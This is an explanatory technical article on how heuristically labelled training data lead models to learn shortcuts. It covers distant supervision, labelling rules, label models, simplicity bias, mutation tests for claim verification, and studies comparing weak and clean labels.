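# Shortcut learning from heuristically labelled data, and how mutation tests expose it

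## Heuristic labels, shortcuts and mutation tests: the basic ideas

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model learns a decision rule that works on data like its training data but fails elsewhere, because the rule depends on an incidental pattern instead of on what the task is about. Automatic labelling is a common source of such patterns. When a program labels training examples by a rule of thumb, the rule leaves traces in the data that a model can learn in place of the task. One of the more direct ways to detect this is a mutation test, which changes an input so that the right answer is known in advance and then checks the model's answer against it.

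### Why programs label large datasets

People use heuristic labels mainly because labelling by hand is expensive. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) pointed out that many tasks need expert labellers, and that a task's specification tends to change along the way, which can force the labellers to start again. They proposed that the experts write short programs instead. For a task with two classes, each program takes an example $x$ and returns $1$, $-1$, or $0$ for no label. In their running example, the task is to decide whether a sentence that mentions a gene and a disease expresses a causal link between them. One program looks the pair up in a database and labels a few sentences fairly accurately, while another applies a cruder heuristic to many more sentences and makes more mistakes.

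Such a program is called a labelling function or, more plainly, a labelling rule. The label it assigns is a heuristic label, which may differ from the true one. A clean label is one that a competent person has given or checked for that particular example. Weak supervision means training on labels that come from rules, existing records or other models instead of from people who judge each example. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) also counts crowd workers among the weak sources, alongside keyword rules, databases, pretrained models and off-the-shelf tools. Crowd labels are somewhat different, since a person at least looked at each example.

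Distant supervision is labelling from a database. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, used it to train a model that extracts relations from text, such as that a certain town lies in a certain country. The hand-labelled corpora they compared their work with contained about 17,000 examples. Freebase, a large public database, supplied 1.8 million known facts to match against Wikipedia, on the assumption that a sentence naming both items in a known relation may well express that relation. Such sentences often do, but if the database lists Nantes as a place in France, the rule also collects a sentence about how Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France, which does not state where Nantes is.

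In *Manual Evaluation Matters*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) measured how often a rule of this kind goes wrong. Their annotators read 9,744 sentences from the test portion of NYT10, a popular dataset that matches Freebase facts to New York Times articles. The automatic labels were wrong for about 53% of the entity pairs. Of the facts that the rule had assigned, 69.1% were correct, and the rule had found only 33.9% of the facts that the annotators found. These figures probably make the dataset as a whole look worse than it is. The annotators read every sentence with a positive label, but among the sentences that the rule had marked as expressing no relation, they read only the 5,000 that a trained model scored as most likely to express one.

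### Claims, evidence and two more labelling rules

A claim and evidence pair consists of a statement and a passage, and the task is to decide whether the passage supports the statement. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia and labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The label describes the relation between the two texts, so a true claim can still be labelled "not enough information" if the passage does not settle it. Distinguishing "refuted" from "not enough information" takes care. Given the claim that Shakira is Canadian and a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, annotators had to choose "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships. A simpler scheme merges these two labels into "not supported".

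FEVER's verdicts are clean labels, though not perfect. Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 examples and found that 91.2% were correct. Most of the errors were in the choice of evidence rather than in the label.

A team of annotators had to produce those verdicts. Wikipedia citations already exist, and each one looks like a positive example, because someone presumably attached the source to the sentence it supports. In *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022) collected about 3.8 million such citations and trained a model to rank the cited source above other passages from a search engine. They acknowledged that the signal could be noisy but found it useful on average.

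Estimates of the noise depend heavily on the sample. Petroni and colleagues closely examined 136 citations and found no evidence for the claim in 41.3% of them, but these were citations that their model had ranked below an alternative and in which crowd workers had already found no evidence. For *WICE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), annotators compared Wikipedia sentences with their sources and judged 33.0% of the sentences supported, 54.7% partly supported and 12.3% unsupported. That sample also leans towards hard cases, because Kamoi and colleagues had first removed every claim that an existing model classified as fully supported.

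The broadest figures come from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations, meaning claims that an author attributes to a source. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations misstate the source and 8.0% do so seriously. In one serious case, authors wrote that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited work that never mentions the condition. The rate varies so much between studies that they would expect a new study to find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%.

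A training set also needs pairs in which the passage fails to support the claim, and the easiest way to get them is to draw a passage at random. FEVER's annotators had recorded no evidence for claims labelled "not enough information", so Thorne and colleagues tried two sources: a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia, and a sentence from the page that their search component ranked closest to the claim. With their stronger model, random sentences gave higher accuracy (88.00% against 80.82%) in a test that assumed perfect retrieval of evidence. They gave lower accuracy (23.53% against 32.57%) in the full system, which had to find its own evidence and got credit for a supported or refuted verdict only if that evidence was correct. The search component returned passages that were on the subject but uninformative, and the model trained on random sentences misclassified them as support or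 refutation. A passage that is on the same subject as the claim but doesn't support it is called a hard negative.

The random rule rarely assigns a wrong label, because a sentence drawn from anywhere in Wikipedia is unlikely to bear on the claim. But it also makes being off-topic a reliable sign of the label.

### Artefact, shortcut and failure

That sign is an artefact, meaning a feature that correlates with the label because of how somebody built the dataset. It exists in the data before anyone trains a model. A shortcut is a decision rule in a trained model that uses an artefact, scores well on similar data and fails when the artefact is absent or reversed. People often also use "shortcut" to mean the artefact itself or an observed failure on new data, though such a failure can have other causes.

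The definition of a shortcut goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which distinguishes three kinds of decision rule that solve the training examples. Some fail on a test set from the same distribution. Shortcuts solve that test set but fail on systematically different data, while the intended solution works on both.

A small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons illustrates shortcut learning. In the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: one based on shape, one based on location and one that counts white pixels, because the moons were smaller. An ordinary test set cannot show which rule the network learned. The network had learned location, and it did no better than guessing on pictures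 where location was no longer tied to category.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut opportunities" for the patterns in data that make shortcuts possible. The term is broader than "artefact" because it also covers natural regularities, such as cows standing on grass, that no dataset builder introduced.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used news corpus that labels articles by publisher. The 21,417 articles from one news agency count as real, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged count as fake. The corpus contains obvious artefacts. The agency's name occurs in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and the subject field takes entirely different values in the two classes. A classifier that used only the subject field therefore reached an F1 score of 1.000 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).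 A model restricted to part of the input in this way is called a partial-input baseline, and it measures how well the label can be predicted without doing the task.

Finding an artefact in a corpus, even an obvious one, does not establish that a model's score depends on it. When Verma removed the agency's name, the subject field and the duplicate articles from this corpus and trained a simple word-based model on what was left, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the model could still identify the publisher from house style alone.

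Poor results on new data also need careful interpretation. On articles about topics absent from training, the simple model's F1 dropped from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Most of that drop came from a different mix of real and fake articles and a badly placed decision threshold; with the original mix restored, F1 was 0.9427. On LIAR, an independent collection of short claims rated by fact-checkers, every model Verma tried ranked true and false items at close to chance. This is much stronger evidence that the models had not learned to judge truth, although some of the failure may be because short claims are very different from news articles.

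### Random and systematic label error

Two datasets can have the same share of wrong labels and pose quite different problems. Write $y$ for the true label, $\tilde y$ for the heuristic label and $x$ for the input. Random label error has the same probability whatever the input:

$$P(\tilde y \neq y \mid x) = \varepsilon .$$

With random label error, the probability that a label is wrong does not depend on the text $x$. When the error is systematic, that probability varies with features of $x$, so a model can predict where the errors fall.

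Labelling rules tend to make systematic errors, because a rule that errs in one situation errs again whenever that situation recurs. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), which uses language models as labelling functions, also warns that heuristics might have more systematic biases than human annotators. Distant supervision assigns a label based on the two names in a sentence, so a model can predict the label from the names alone, even when the label is wrong. Gao and colleagues noticed that BERT, a pretrained language model, tended to report relations between names that were linked in the database but not in any sentence in the data. They suspected that the model had learned cues from the names alone, and tested a variant with the names hidden. They also suggested that BERT might have already learned many of these facts during pretraining. The observation alone does not show which explanation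 is correct.

### A toy dataset

An invented dataset of 1,000 claim and evidence pairs illustrates these ideas. A passage cited for a claim is labelled as supporting it, and a passage from an unrelated article is labelled as not supporting it. One of the claims is that the Arlen bridge opened in 1931.

| Passage | Pairs | Heuristic label | True label | What the passage might look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
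| Cited, supports the claim | 400 | supported | supported | "Traffic first crossed the Arlen bridge in May 1931." |
| Cited, does not support the claim | 100 | supported | not supported | "The Arlen bridge has two lanes and a footpath." |
| From an unrelated article | 500 | not supported | not supported | "Barn owls hunt mainly at night." |

The heuristic labels are right for 900 of the 1,000 pairs. Flipping 100 labels at random would give the same 10% error rate, but these errors follow a pattern. Of the 600 pairs whose true label is "not supported", the rules mislabel all 100 in which the claim and passage share a subject, and none of the other 500. Sharing a subject is an artefact that matches the heuristic label in every pair, so a model that checked only for a shared subject would reproduce all 1,000 labels.

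One failed citation in five is a round number and a little high. It equals the upper limit of Baethge and Jergas's confidence interval for all errors (14.1% to 20.0%) and is well above their figure of 8.0% for serious errors.

Ratner and colleagues' proof that their method works also doesn't cover this pattern. They assumed that once the labelling functions have voted, the features of an input hold no further information about its true class. In the toy dataset the features do hold further information, because the wording of the passage shows which 100 of the 500 pairs with the heuristic label "supported" are wrong.

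### Mutation tests

A mutation test makes a controlled change to an input, with an effect on the correct answer that is known in advance. For example, a tester could change the year in the bridge claim to 1951 and leave the passage about May 1931 as it is. The correct answer then changes from supported to not supported. A model that compares the two texts should change its answer too, but a model that only matches subjects will not, because both texts are still about the same bridge.

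The identical-pair test replaces the evidence with an exact copy of the claim. The correct answer is then "supported", even if the heuristic label on the original pair was wrong. An evidence shuffle gives each claim in a dataset the evidence from another item, while the claims and labels stay fixed. If the model still scores better than guessing, the extra accuracy cannot have come from matching each claim to its own evidence.

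The expected label for a mutated claim sometimes depends on a convention. For example, changing the nationality in a claim about a singer makes the label "not enough information" under FEVER's guidelines, although a tester might have expected "refuted".

In software engineering, mutation testing means making small deliberate changes to a program to see whether the existing tests then fail. A mutation test on a model changes the input and leaves the model unchanged, which makes it closer to metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a 1998 report that later appeared online, describes how programmers can use that method to build new test cases from earlier successful ones without an independent source of correct outputs. In claim verification, Thorne and colleagues used "mutations" for claims that annotators had negated, paraphrased or otherwise altered, but other annotators determined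 the labels afterwards.

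## Theory: why a model learns the labelling rule

Training rewards a classifier for predicting the labels in its training set. If a labelling rule assigned those labels, predicting the rule's output improves the model's score, whether or not the rule is right. A short derivation makes this exact and shows why a model can tolerate a lot of random label error yet fully reproduce a small amount of systematic error.

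### What cross-entropy rewards

Most classifiers train on a loss called cross-entropy. Write $1$ for "supported" and $0$ for "not supported", and let $q(x)$ be the probability of "supported" that the model outputs for an input $x$. The loss is $-\log q(x)$ if the label is $1$ and $-\log(1-q(x))$ if it is $0$, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. Now let $\tilde p(x) = P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x)$ be the probability that the heuristic label is "supported". The average loss at $x$ is

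$$-\tilde p(x)\log q(x) - (1-\tilde p(x))\log(1-q(x)).$$

Its derivative with respect to $q(x)$ is

$$-\frac{\tilde p(x)}{q(x)} + \frac{1-\tilde p(x)}{1-q(x)},$$

which equals zero only when $q(x)=\tilde p(x)$. The loss curves upwards everywhere, so this point is its minimum. The true label $y$ appears nowhere in the calculation. Training therefore pushes the model towards $P(\tilde y=1\mid x)$, while the user wants $p(x) = P(y=1\mid x)$.

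That is the target for an ideal model, which can output any value at any input and has unlimited data. A real network shares its weights across all inputs and often stops training early, so it may not reach that target.

### Random flips

Suppose every label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, whatever the input. The heuristic label is then "supported" in two cases: the true label was "supported" and did not flip, or it was "not supported" and did. Adding the two gives

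$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(x) + \varepsilon\,(1-p(x)) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p(x) + \varepsilon .$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p(x)-\tfrac12\right).$$

The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so $\tilde p(x)$ is above one half exactly when $p(x)$ is. With 20% of labels flipped, an input whose true probability is 0.9 gets a learned probability of 0.74, which makes the model less confident but leaves the best decision unchanged.

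Models tolerate even more label noise when there are more classes, provided the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, put the threshold for $c$ classes at $(c-1)/c$, or 90% wrong labels for ten classes.

Random flips do increase the amount of data a model needs. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of the signal survives at each input. For two classes, the measure is the ratio of $\tilde p(x)-\frac12$ to $p(x)-\frac12$, or zero if the ratio is negative. Under random flips it equals $1-2\varepsilon$ everywhere. The paper's bounds imply that, in the worst case, keeping the error from limited data constant takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many examples, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

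### Error that depends on the input

If the flip probability varies with the input, $\varepsilon(x)$ takes the place of $\varepsilon$:

$$\tilde p(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon(x))\left(p(x)-\tfrac12\right).$$

This assumes that both true labels flip at the same rate at a given $x$. Whether the best prediction of the heuristic label is also the correct answer now depends on $\varepsilon(x)$ at each input, not on the average error rate across the dataset. Where $\varepsilon(x)$ exceeds one half, the factor turns negative and the best prediction is wrong. More data of the same kind only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

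Zhu and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this using the heuristic labels alone. Two worlds can have the same inputs and the same heuristic labels, with the labels in one region right in the first world and wrong in the second. A learner receives identical data in both, so it must fail in one of them. With two classes, the unavoidable extra error in the worst case is half the share of inputs in that region. Ordinary training that ignores label error has extra error of at most the whole share, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, derived a similar limit and said it gives some justification for adding clean labels.

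Label errors that depend on the input do not necessarily stop a model from learning the right rule. Zhu and colleagues studied an image dataset in which human annotators had mislabelled 40.21% of the images, and estimated that these errors change the best decision for no more than 4% of inputs. Presumably annotators found some images harder than others but seldom agreed on the same wrong label.

A labelling rule that mislabels an input gives it the same wrong label every time. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a rule reading only the input is a fixed function of it, so the error probability at each input is either 0 or 1. Wherever such a rule is wrong, the best prediction of its label is therefore also wrong.

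Experiments agree with the derivation, though none is a clean test of it. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial points in a plane. Accuracy dropped markedly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong when they concentrated the errors far from the true class boundaries, but evenly spread errors at those levels did little harm. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learning addition tolerated up to 80% random labels, but did worse when trained on their own earlier answers than on randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy.

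Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a ticket. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing the same share with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. They ran each condition once, on text written by a language model. The second kind of error depends on the class and not on the wording, so a labelling rule, whose errors can depend on the wording, can do more harm.

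*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence for text and real labelling rules. BERT's accuracy fell by about 10% on English news when 70% of the labels were wrong at random. It fell by up to 35% on Hausa news, where keyword rules had got about half the labels wrong. These drops are not directly comparable, because the Hausa training set had 2,045 examples and the English one 108,000. The losses on the training examples are more informative. With random errors, the wrongly labelled examples had clearly higher losses than the others when training stopped, so the loss alone could identify most of them. With the keyword rules, the losses of the two groups overlapped much more, because BERT had fitted right and wrong labels at similar rates.

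### The toy dataset's arithmetic

In the toy dataset, the heuristic labels all 500 cited pairs "supported", including the 100 whose passage does not support the claim. Two decision rules compare as follows.

| Decision rule | 400 cited, supporting | 100 cited, not supporting | 500 unrelated | Agrees with heuristic label | Agrees with true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge support perfectly | supported | not supported | not supported | 900 | 1,000 |
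| Same subject means supported | supported | supported | not supported | 1,000 | 900 |

Training favours the second rule because it gives a lower loss. A model that judged support perfectly but used no other information would minimise its loss by giving "supported" a probability of 1 for the 400 supporting pairs and 1/6 for the other 600, since 100 of those 600 carry that label. Its average loss would be 0.39 bits per pair, whereas the subject rule brings the loss to zero. An ordinary test set does not reveal the mistake, because the same labelling rules produced its labels. The perfect reader scores about 90% on it and the shortcut scores 100%, so a developer who picks the model with the best test score will pick the shortcut.

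Random errors at the same rate would reverse the ranking. If 10% of the true labels flipped at random, the perfect reader would agree with about 900 labels. The subject rule would agree with about 820, made up of about 810 of the 900 pairs it gets right and about 10 of the 100 it gets wrong.

A model can learn the shortcut even when every label is correct. If every cited passage supported its claim, both rules would agree with every label, so the data would not favour either rule.

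### When a model corrects its labels

Models trained on heuristic labels are sometimes more accurate than the labels. Lang and colleagues studied this with film reviews and a deliberately crude rule. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse holds, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. A model that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by putting large weights on those two words and none on the rest. They instead trained a simple classifier on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text produced by a pretrained model. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the classifier got only 4% of them wrong in the worst of five runs. Of the positive reviews it covered, the rule mislabelled 33%, and the classifier did no better, with 35% wrong.

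Their theory attributes the correction to similarity between examples. Suppose a wrongly labelled example has many close neighbours with the same true label, and the rule labelled those neighbours correctly. A model that gives similar answers to similar inputs then cannot fit the wrong label without also making mistakes on the neighbours, which raises its loss.

The toy dataset does not meet this condition if "neighbour" means a paraphrase. The wrongly labelled passages are all about the claim's subject, while the correctly labelled passages with the same true label are all about other subjects, such as owls. A paraphrase of "The Arlen bridge has two lanes and a footpath" is still about the bridge, so it cannot be one of those correctly labelled passages.

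### Letting several rules vote

Data programming, which the 2016 paper of that name introduced, tries to reduce label error by combining many rules. It works in four steps:

1. Each rule votes "supported" or "not supported" on an example, or abstains. In the basic version, rule $i$ votes with probability $\beta_i$ and is right with probability $\alpha_i$ when it votes. Given the true label, the rules err independently of one another.
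2. A statistical model of the votes, called a label model, estimates these probabilities without any true labels. It picks the values that make the observed votes most probable, allowing for both possible true labels of every example.
3. Bayes' rule turns the votes on each example into a probability. If the classes are equally common, each vote adds or subtracts $\log\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}$ from the log-odds of "supported", so one rule with accuracy 0.9 counts for as much as 2.6 rules with accuracy 0.7.
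4. The final model trains on these probabilities. Its loss on an example is the average of the losses for the two possible labels, weighted by how probable each one is.

It may seem odd that anyone can estimate accuracy without true labels in step 2. The information comes from how often the rules agree. Two independent rules that always vote agree with probability $\alpha_i\alpha_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)$, which rearranges to

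$$2\,P(\text{agree}) - 1 = (2\alpha_i-1)(2\alpha_j-1).$$

Three rules give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. For example, if each pair agrees 58% of the time and all three rules are better than chance, each has accuracy 0.7.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a working system. Users write the rules as short Python functions, and the final model is typically a neural network. The network can classify examples that the rules don't cover. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, it correctly classified a sentence about myasthenia gravis appearing as weakness after magnesium, which none of the team's 33 rules had labelled. Snorkel and similar systems have often improved on single heuristics.

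The cross-entropy argument still applies, however. The loss in step 4 is lowest when the final model outputs the label model's probability, so the target is now the combined vote of the rules instead of the output of one rule. Lang and colleagues also object to the assumption behind the 2016 proof, because training a classifier on the text would be useless if the votes left nothing more to learn from it.

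### Rules that share a cue

The combined vote can be badly overconfident. Suppose three rules, each with accuracy 0.7, all vote "supported", and the two classes are equally common. If the rules err independently, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} \approx 0.93 .$$

If all three rules depend on the same cue, the second and third votes add no information and the probability is only 0.7. In the toy dataset, one rule might check for a citation, another for a name that occurs in both texts, and a third for a matching article title. All three would vote "supported" for the passage about the bridge's two lanes.

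Reaching 0.93 requires knowing the rules' accuracies in advance. A label model that estimates them from how often the rules agree does worse, because rules that copy each other always agree. With an agreement rate of 1, the equation above gives an accuracy of 1, so the label model assigns labels with complete certainty.

The Snorkel paper gives an extreme example with ten rules. Five always vote together and are right half the time, while the other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten err independently estimates the accuracy of the identical rules at 100% and of the accurate rules at 50%. This happens because treating the five identical votes as the truth fits them perfectly, which raises the probability of the data more than fitting the accurate rules would.

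Ratner and colleagues report that users often wrote dependent rules. Typical examples were slight variations on one search pattern, rules that read the same text before and after its word forms were simplified, and rules that used databases with overlapping contents.

Later label models handle dependence between rules in several ways. At first, users had to declare it, for example by marking two rules as similar or one as a correction of the other. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach et al., 2017) showed how to infer the dependencies from the votes. Snorkel adopted this approach and also chose automatically how many correlations to include. When its developers pooled 125 rules that different users had written for finding married couples in news text, the label model reached an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best single user's rules. *Learning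 Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma et al., 2019) recovers the pattern of dependencies first and then solves for the rules' accuracies. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) gives a confidence interval for each label probability.

Many users still assume independence. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021) noted that popular software libraries commonly ignore dependence because the correct structure is hard to define. Inferring this structure can also fail. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), a standard method marked every classifier as dependent on every other, and the label model then had trouble converging. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes a search engine in which minor violations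 of independence hardly harmed the final ranking, but three rules that read the same cue are more than a minor violation.

Even a label model that handles dependence perfectly corrects only the confidence. In the toy dataset, it would give every cited pair a probability of 0.8, because 400 of the 500 are supported. The final model would learn to output 0.8 whenever the claim and passage share a subject, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would still classify all 500 as supported.

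### The preference for simple features

When a shortcut and the intended rule fit the labels equally well, the outcome depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Their networks relied on the simplest feature alone, and scrambling the complex ones did not change the output. The result held across several network types, on artificial and image data.

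Networks may even rely on a less predictive feature if it is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can pick it up, which they call availability. When the intended feature was right 90% of the time, networks were still biased towards a less accurate shortcut that was four times as available. Deeper networks were more biased.

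One objection is that "simple" has no agreed definition. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists candidates including few straight pieces in the decision boundary, low frequency, few parameters and a short description. He expects them to correlate closely in practice. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, add that "feature" lacks a general definition too, which is why earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images. They supply a definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The cause of the simplicity bias is also unsettled. One explanation is that training favours decision boundaries that lie far from the data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the preference for shortcuts persisted when they controlled for this distance, so distance cannot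 be the whole explanation.

The bias also has limits. Paren trained networks on strings of bits. Each feature was the parity of a hidden subset of the bits (whether it contained an odd or even number of ones). With two competing features and at least 80,000 examples, both transformers and simpler feedforward networks learned to use the better one. With five weak, short features and one perfect but longer one, and only 8,000 examples, both usually missed the perfect feature once it spanned ten bits or more. Unlimited fresh examples helped the feedforward networks, but the transformers often did worse. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks do not entirely ignore complex features when the simple ones work only for some groups of examples. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the bias depends on design choices, especially the activation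 function, and is useful on average.

Most of this work concerns networks trained from scratch on small problems, but there is some evidence from language. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on ordinary text learn interactions among few words before interactions among many. A model therefore probably learns to match a name in two texts before it learns to judge support. But a pretrained model may have learned a good deal about both before it is trained on heuristic labels, so results from small networks may not carry over.

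Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when more data will displace a shortcut. They treat learning as compression. The learner picks the model $m$ with the smallest total cost

$$L(m) + N\,D(m),$$

where $L(m)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(m)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's misfit costs. With little data the first term dominates and a simple shortcut wins. As $N$ grows, a complex model wins if it fits better. Networks that they trained on coloured, watermarked digits changed features in the order the formula predicts. More data can also do harm, because it can make complex cues that are peculiar to one source worth learning.

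Applied to the toy dataset, the formula gives different results for clean and heuristic labels. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that judges support takes 10,000 more bits to describe than one that matches subjects. With clean labels, subject matching misfits by 0.36 bits per pair, so the formula favours judging support after about 28,000 pairs. With heuristic labels, subject matching fits perfectly and judging support misfits by 0.39 bits per pair. The shortcut is then simpler and fits these labels better, and each additional pair labelled by the same rules increases its advantage.

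## Comparing heuristic labels with clean labels

To measure how much heuristic labels harm performance in practice, researchers train similar models on either heuristic or clean labels. They test all the models on clean data, since test labels from the same rules would hide the rules' mistakes. In these comparisons, heuristic labels do well when clean labels are scarce, but badly when the mistakes in real inputs look different from the ones the rules produce.

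### Scientific claims

In *MULTIVERS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) trained a model to decide whether a research paper's abstract supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. They built extra training pairs from two sources. The first was paper titles that state a finding, for example that vitamin B6 supplements increase immune responses in critically ill patients. They treated each title as a claim and the paper's abstract as the evidence, and automatically negated some titles to get refuted claims. This gave 58,370 claims. The second source was a dataset on clinical trials that records whether a treatment raised or lowered an outcome. They used templates to turn these records into another 7,395 claims.

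They first trained the model on FEVER's human-labelled Wikipedia claims, either alone or together with these scientific claims. They then either skipped further training or trained the model on 45 or all of the clean claims in a target dataset. SciFact contains claims rewritten from citations in biomedical papers, and the other two datasets contain claims about COVID-19. The F1 scores measure how well the model finds and labels the abstracts that support or refute a claim.

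| Clean target claims | First training stage | HealthVer | COVIDFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FEVER | 1.3 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
| None | FEVER and heuristic labels | 30.7 | 47.2 | 46.7 |
| 45 | FEVER | 53.4 | 74.4 | 54.5 |
| 45 | FEVER and heuristic labels | 54.7 | 69.7 | 63.3 |
| All | FEVER | 77.1 | 77.4 | 67.9 |
| All | FEVER and heuristic labels | 77.6 | 77.3 | 72.5 |

Without any clean target claims, the heuristic labels improved results substantially. Most of the gain was in recall, because the model trained only on Wikipedia missed most of the abstracts that supported or refuted a claim. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning when to give a verdict on scientific text, rather than from getting better at comparing a claim with its evidence. Consistent with this, adding 45 clean claims to FEVER helped more on all three datasets than adding 65,765 heuristically labelled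 ones. With all the clean claims, the heuristic labels still clearly helped only on SciFact.

A cruder rule in the same study seems to have lowered performance. Some models also need labels for the sentences that contain the evidence, so Wadden and colleagues marked the sentences most similar to the claim. When they checked this rule on data with known answers, its top choice was right less than half the time. Without clean target claims, a model trained on these sentence labels reached an F1 of 22.5 on SciFact, while a model that made its predictions in the same two steps but was not trained on these labels reached 28.3. The two models also differed in how much of each abstract they were given during training, so the sentence labels may not explain the whole difference.

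### How many clean labels it takes to catch up

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, measured how many clean labels a developer needs before weak supervision stops being useful. They fine-tuned pretrained language models in three ways:

1. on the clean labels alone;
2. on labels from a majority vote of rules, using the clean labels only to decide when to stop;
3. on the rule labels first and then on the clean labels.

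The crossover point is the number of clean labels the first model needs to match the better of the other two. Zhang and colleagues argued that existing benchmarks were too easy, and chose tasks that had many classes, had classes of very uneven size, or required expert knowledge.

| Task | Classes | Crossover point | Clean labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions to a bank (Banking77) | 77 | over 1,000 | over 13 |
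| Product categories of Amazon reviews (Amazon31) | 31 | over 1,000 | over 32 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 10 | about 1,600 | about 160 |
| Unfair clauses in terms of service (Claude9) | 9 | not reached at 200 | – |

Better rules raised the crossover point. For ChemProt, the team consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience, changed some keywords and made seven rules account for the distance between the two names. The share of correct labels rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover point doubled from about 800. The team also reused existing English rules on Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant, after machine-translating the requests into English, and got crossover points above 1,000 in both languages.

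But the gain can be small even when the crossover point is high. On ChemProt, training on the rule labels before the clean ones raised accuracy from 50.4% to 62.5% with 100 clean labels, but only from 77.3% to 77.8% with 803.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Weaker Than You Think*. They trained models on eight datasets with existing labelling rules, using five methods that ranged from plain fine-tuning to elaborate schemes for handling noisy labels. Each method has settings, including when to stop training, and published results usually relied on a clean validation set to choose them. Zhu and colleagues compared choosing the settings with clean validation labels, with validation labels from the same rules, and at random. Every method was more accurate than the rules themselves when clean labels were used, but the methods barely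 beat the rules when rule labels were used, and the chosen models were then no better than those with random settings.

They then fine-tuned directly on the clean examples that the other methods used only for validation. With fewer than five examples per class, this did worse than COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods. With ten per class, direct fine-tuning beat COSINE on most of the text classification datasets. On a named entity dataset with 18 classes, it needed 400 clean sentences to do so, only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences COSINE had used.

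The simplest way to combine the two kinds of label, fine-tuning on the rule labels and then on the clean ones, worked best. It matched or beat the elaborate methods even when those were also followed by fine-tuning on the clean labels. But with 50 clean examples per class (500 sentences for named entities), weak supervision added less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets.

Clean validation data probably matters so much because of the order in which a model learns. Zhu and colleagues trained models on rule labels and scored them throughout against both clean and rule labels. A model pretrained on 100 billion words at first predicted the clean labels better than the rule labels, then drifted towards the rules. Models pretrained on one million or ten million words fitted the rule labels sooner and struggled to outperform them at any point. A developer can therefore use clean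 validation data to stop training before the drift, but can't use rule-labelled data for this because the model's score on it improves as the model drifts.

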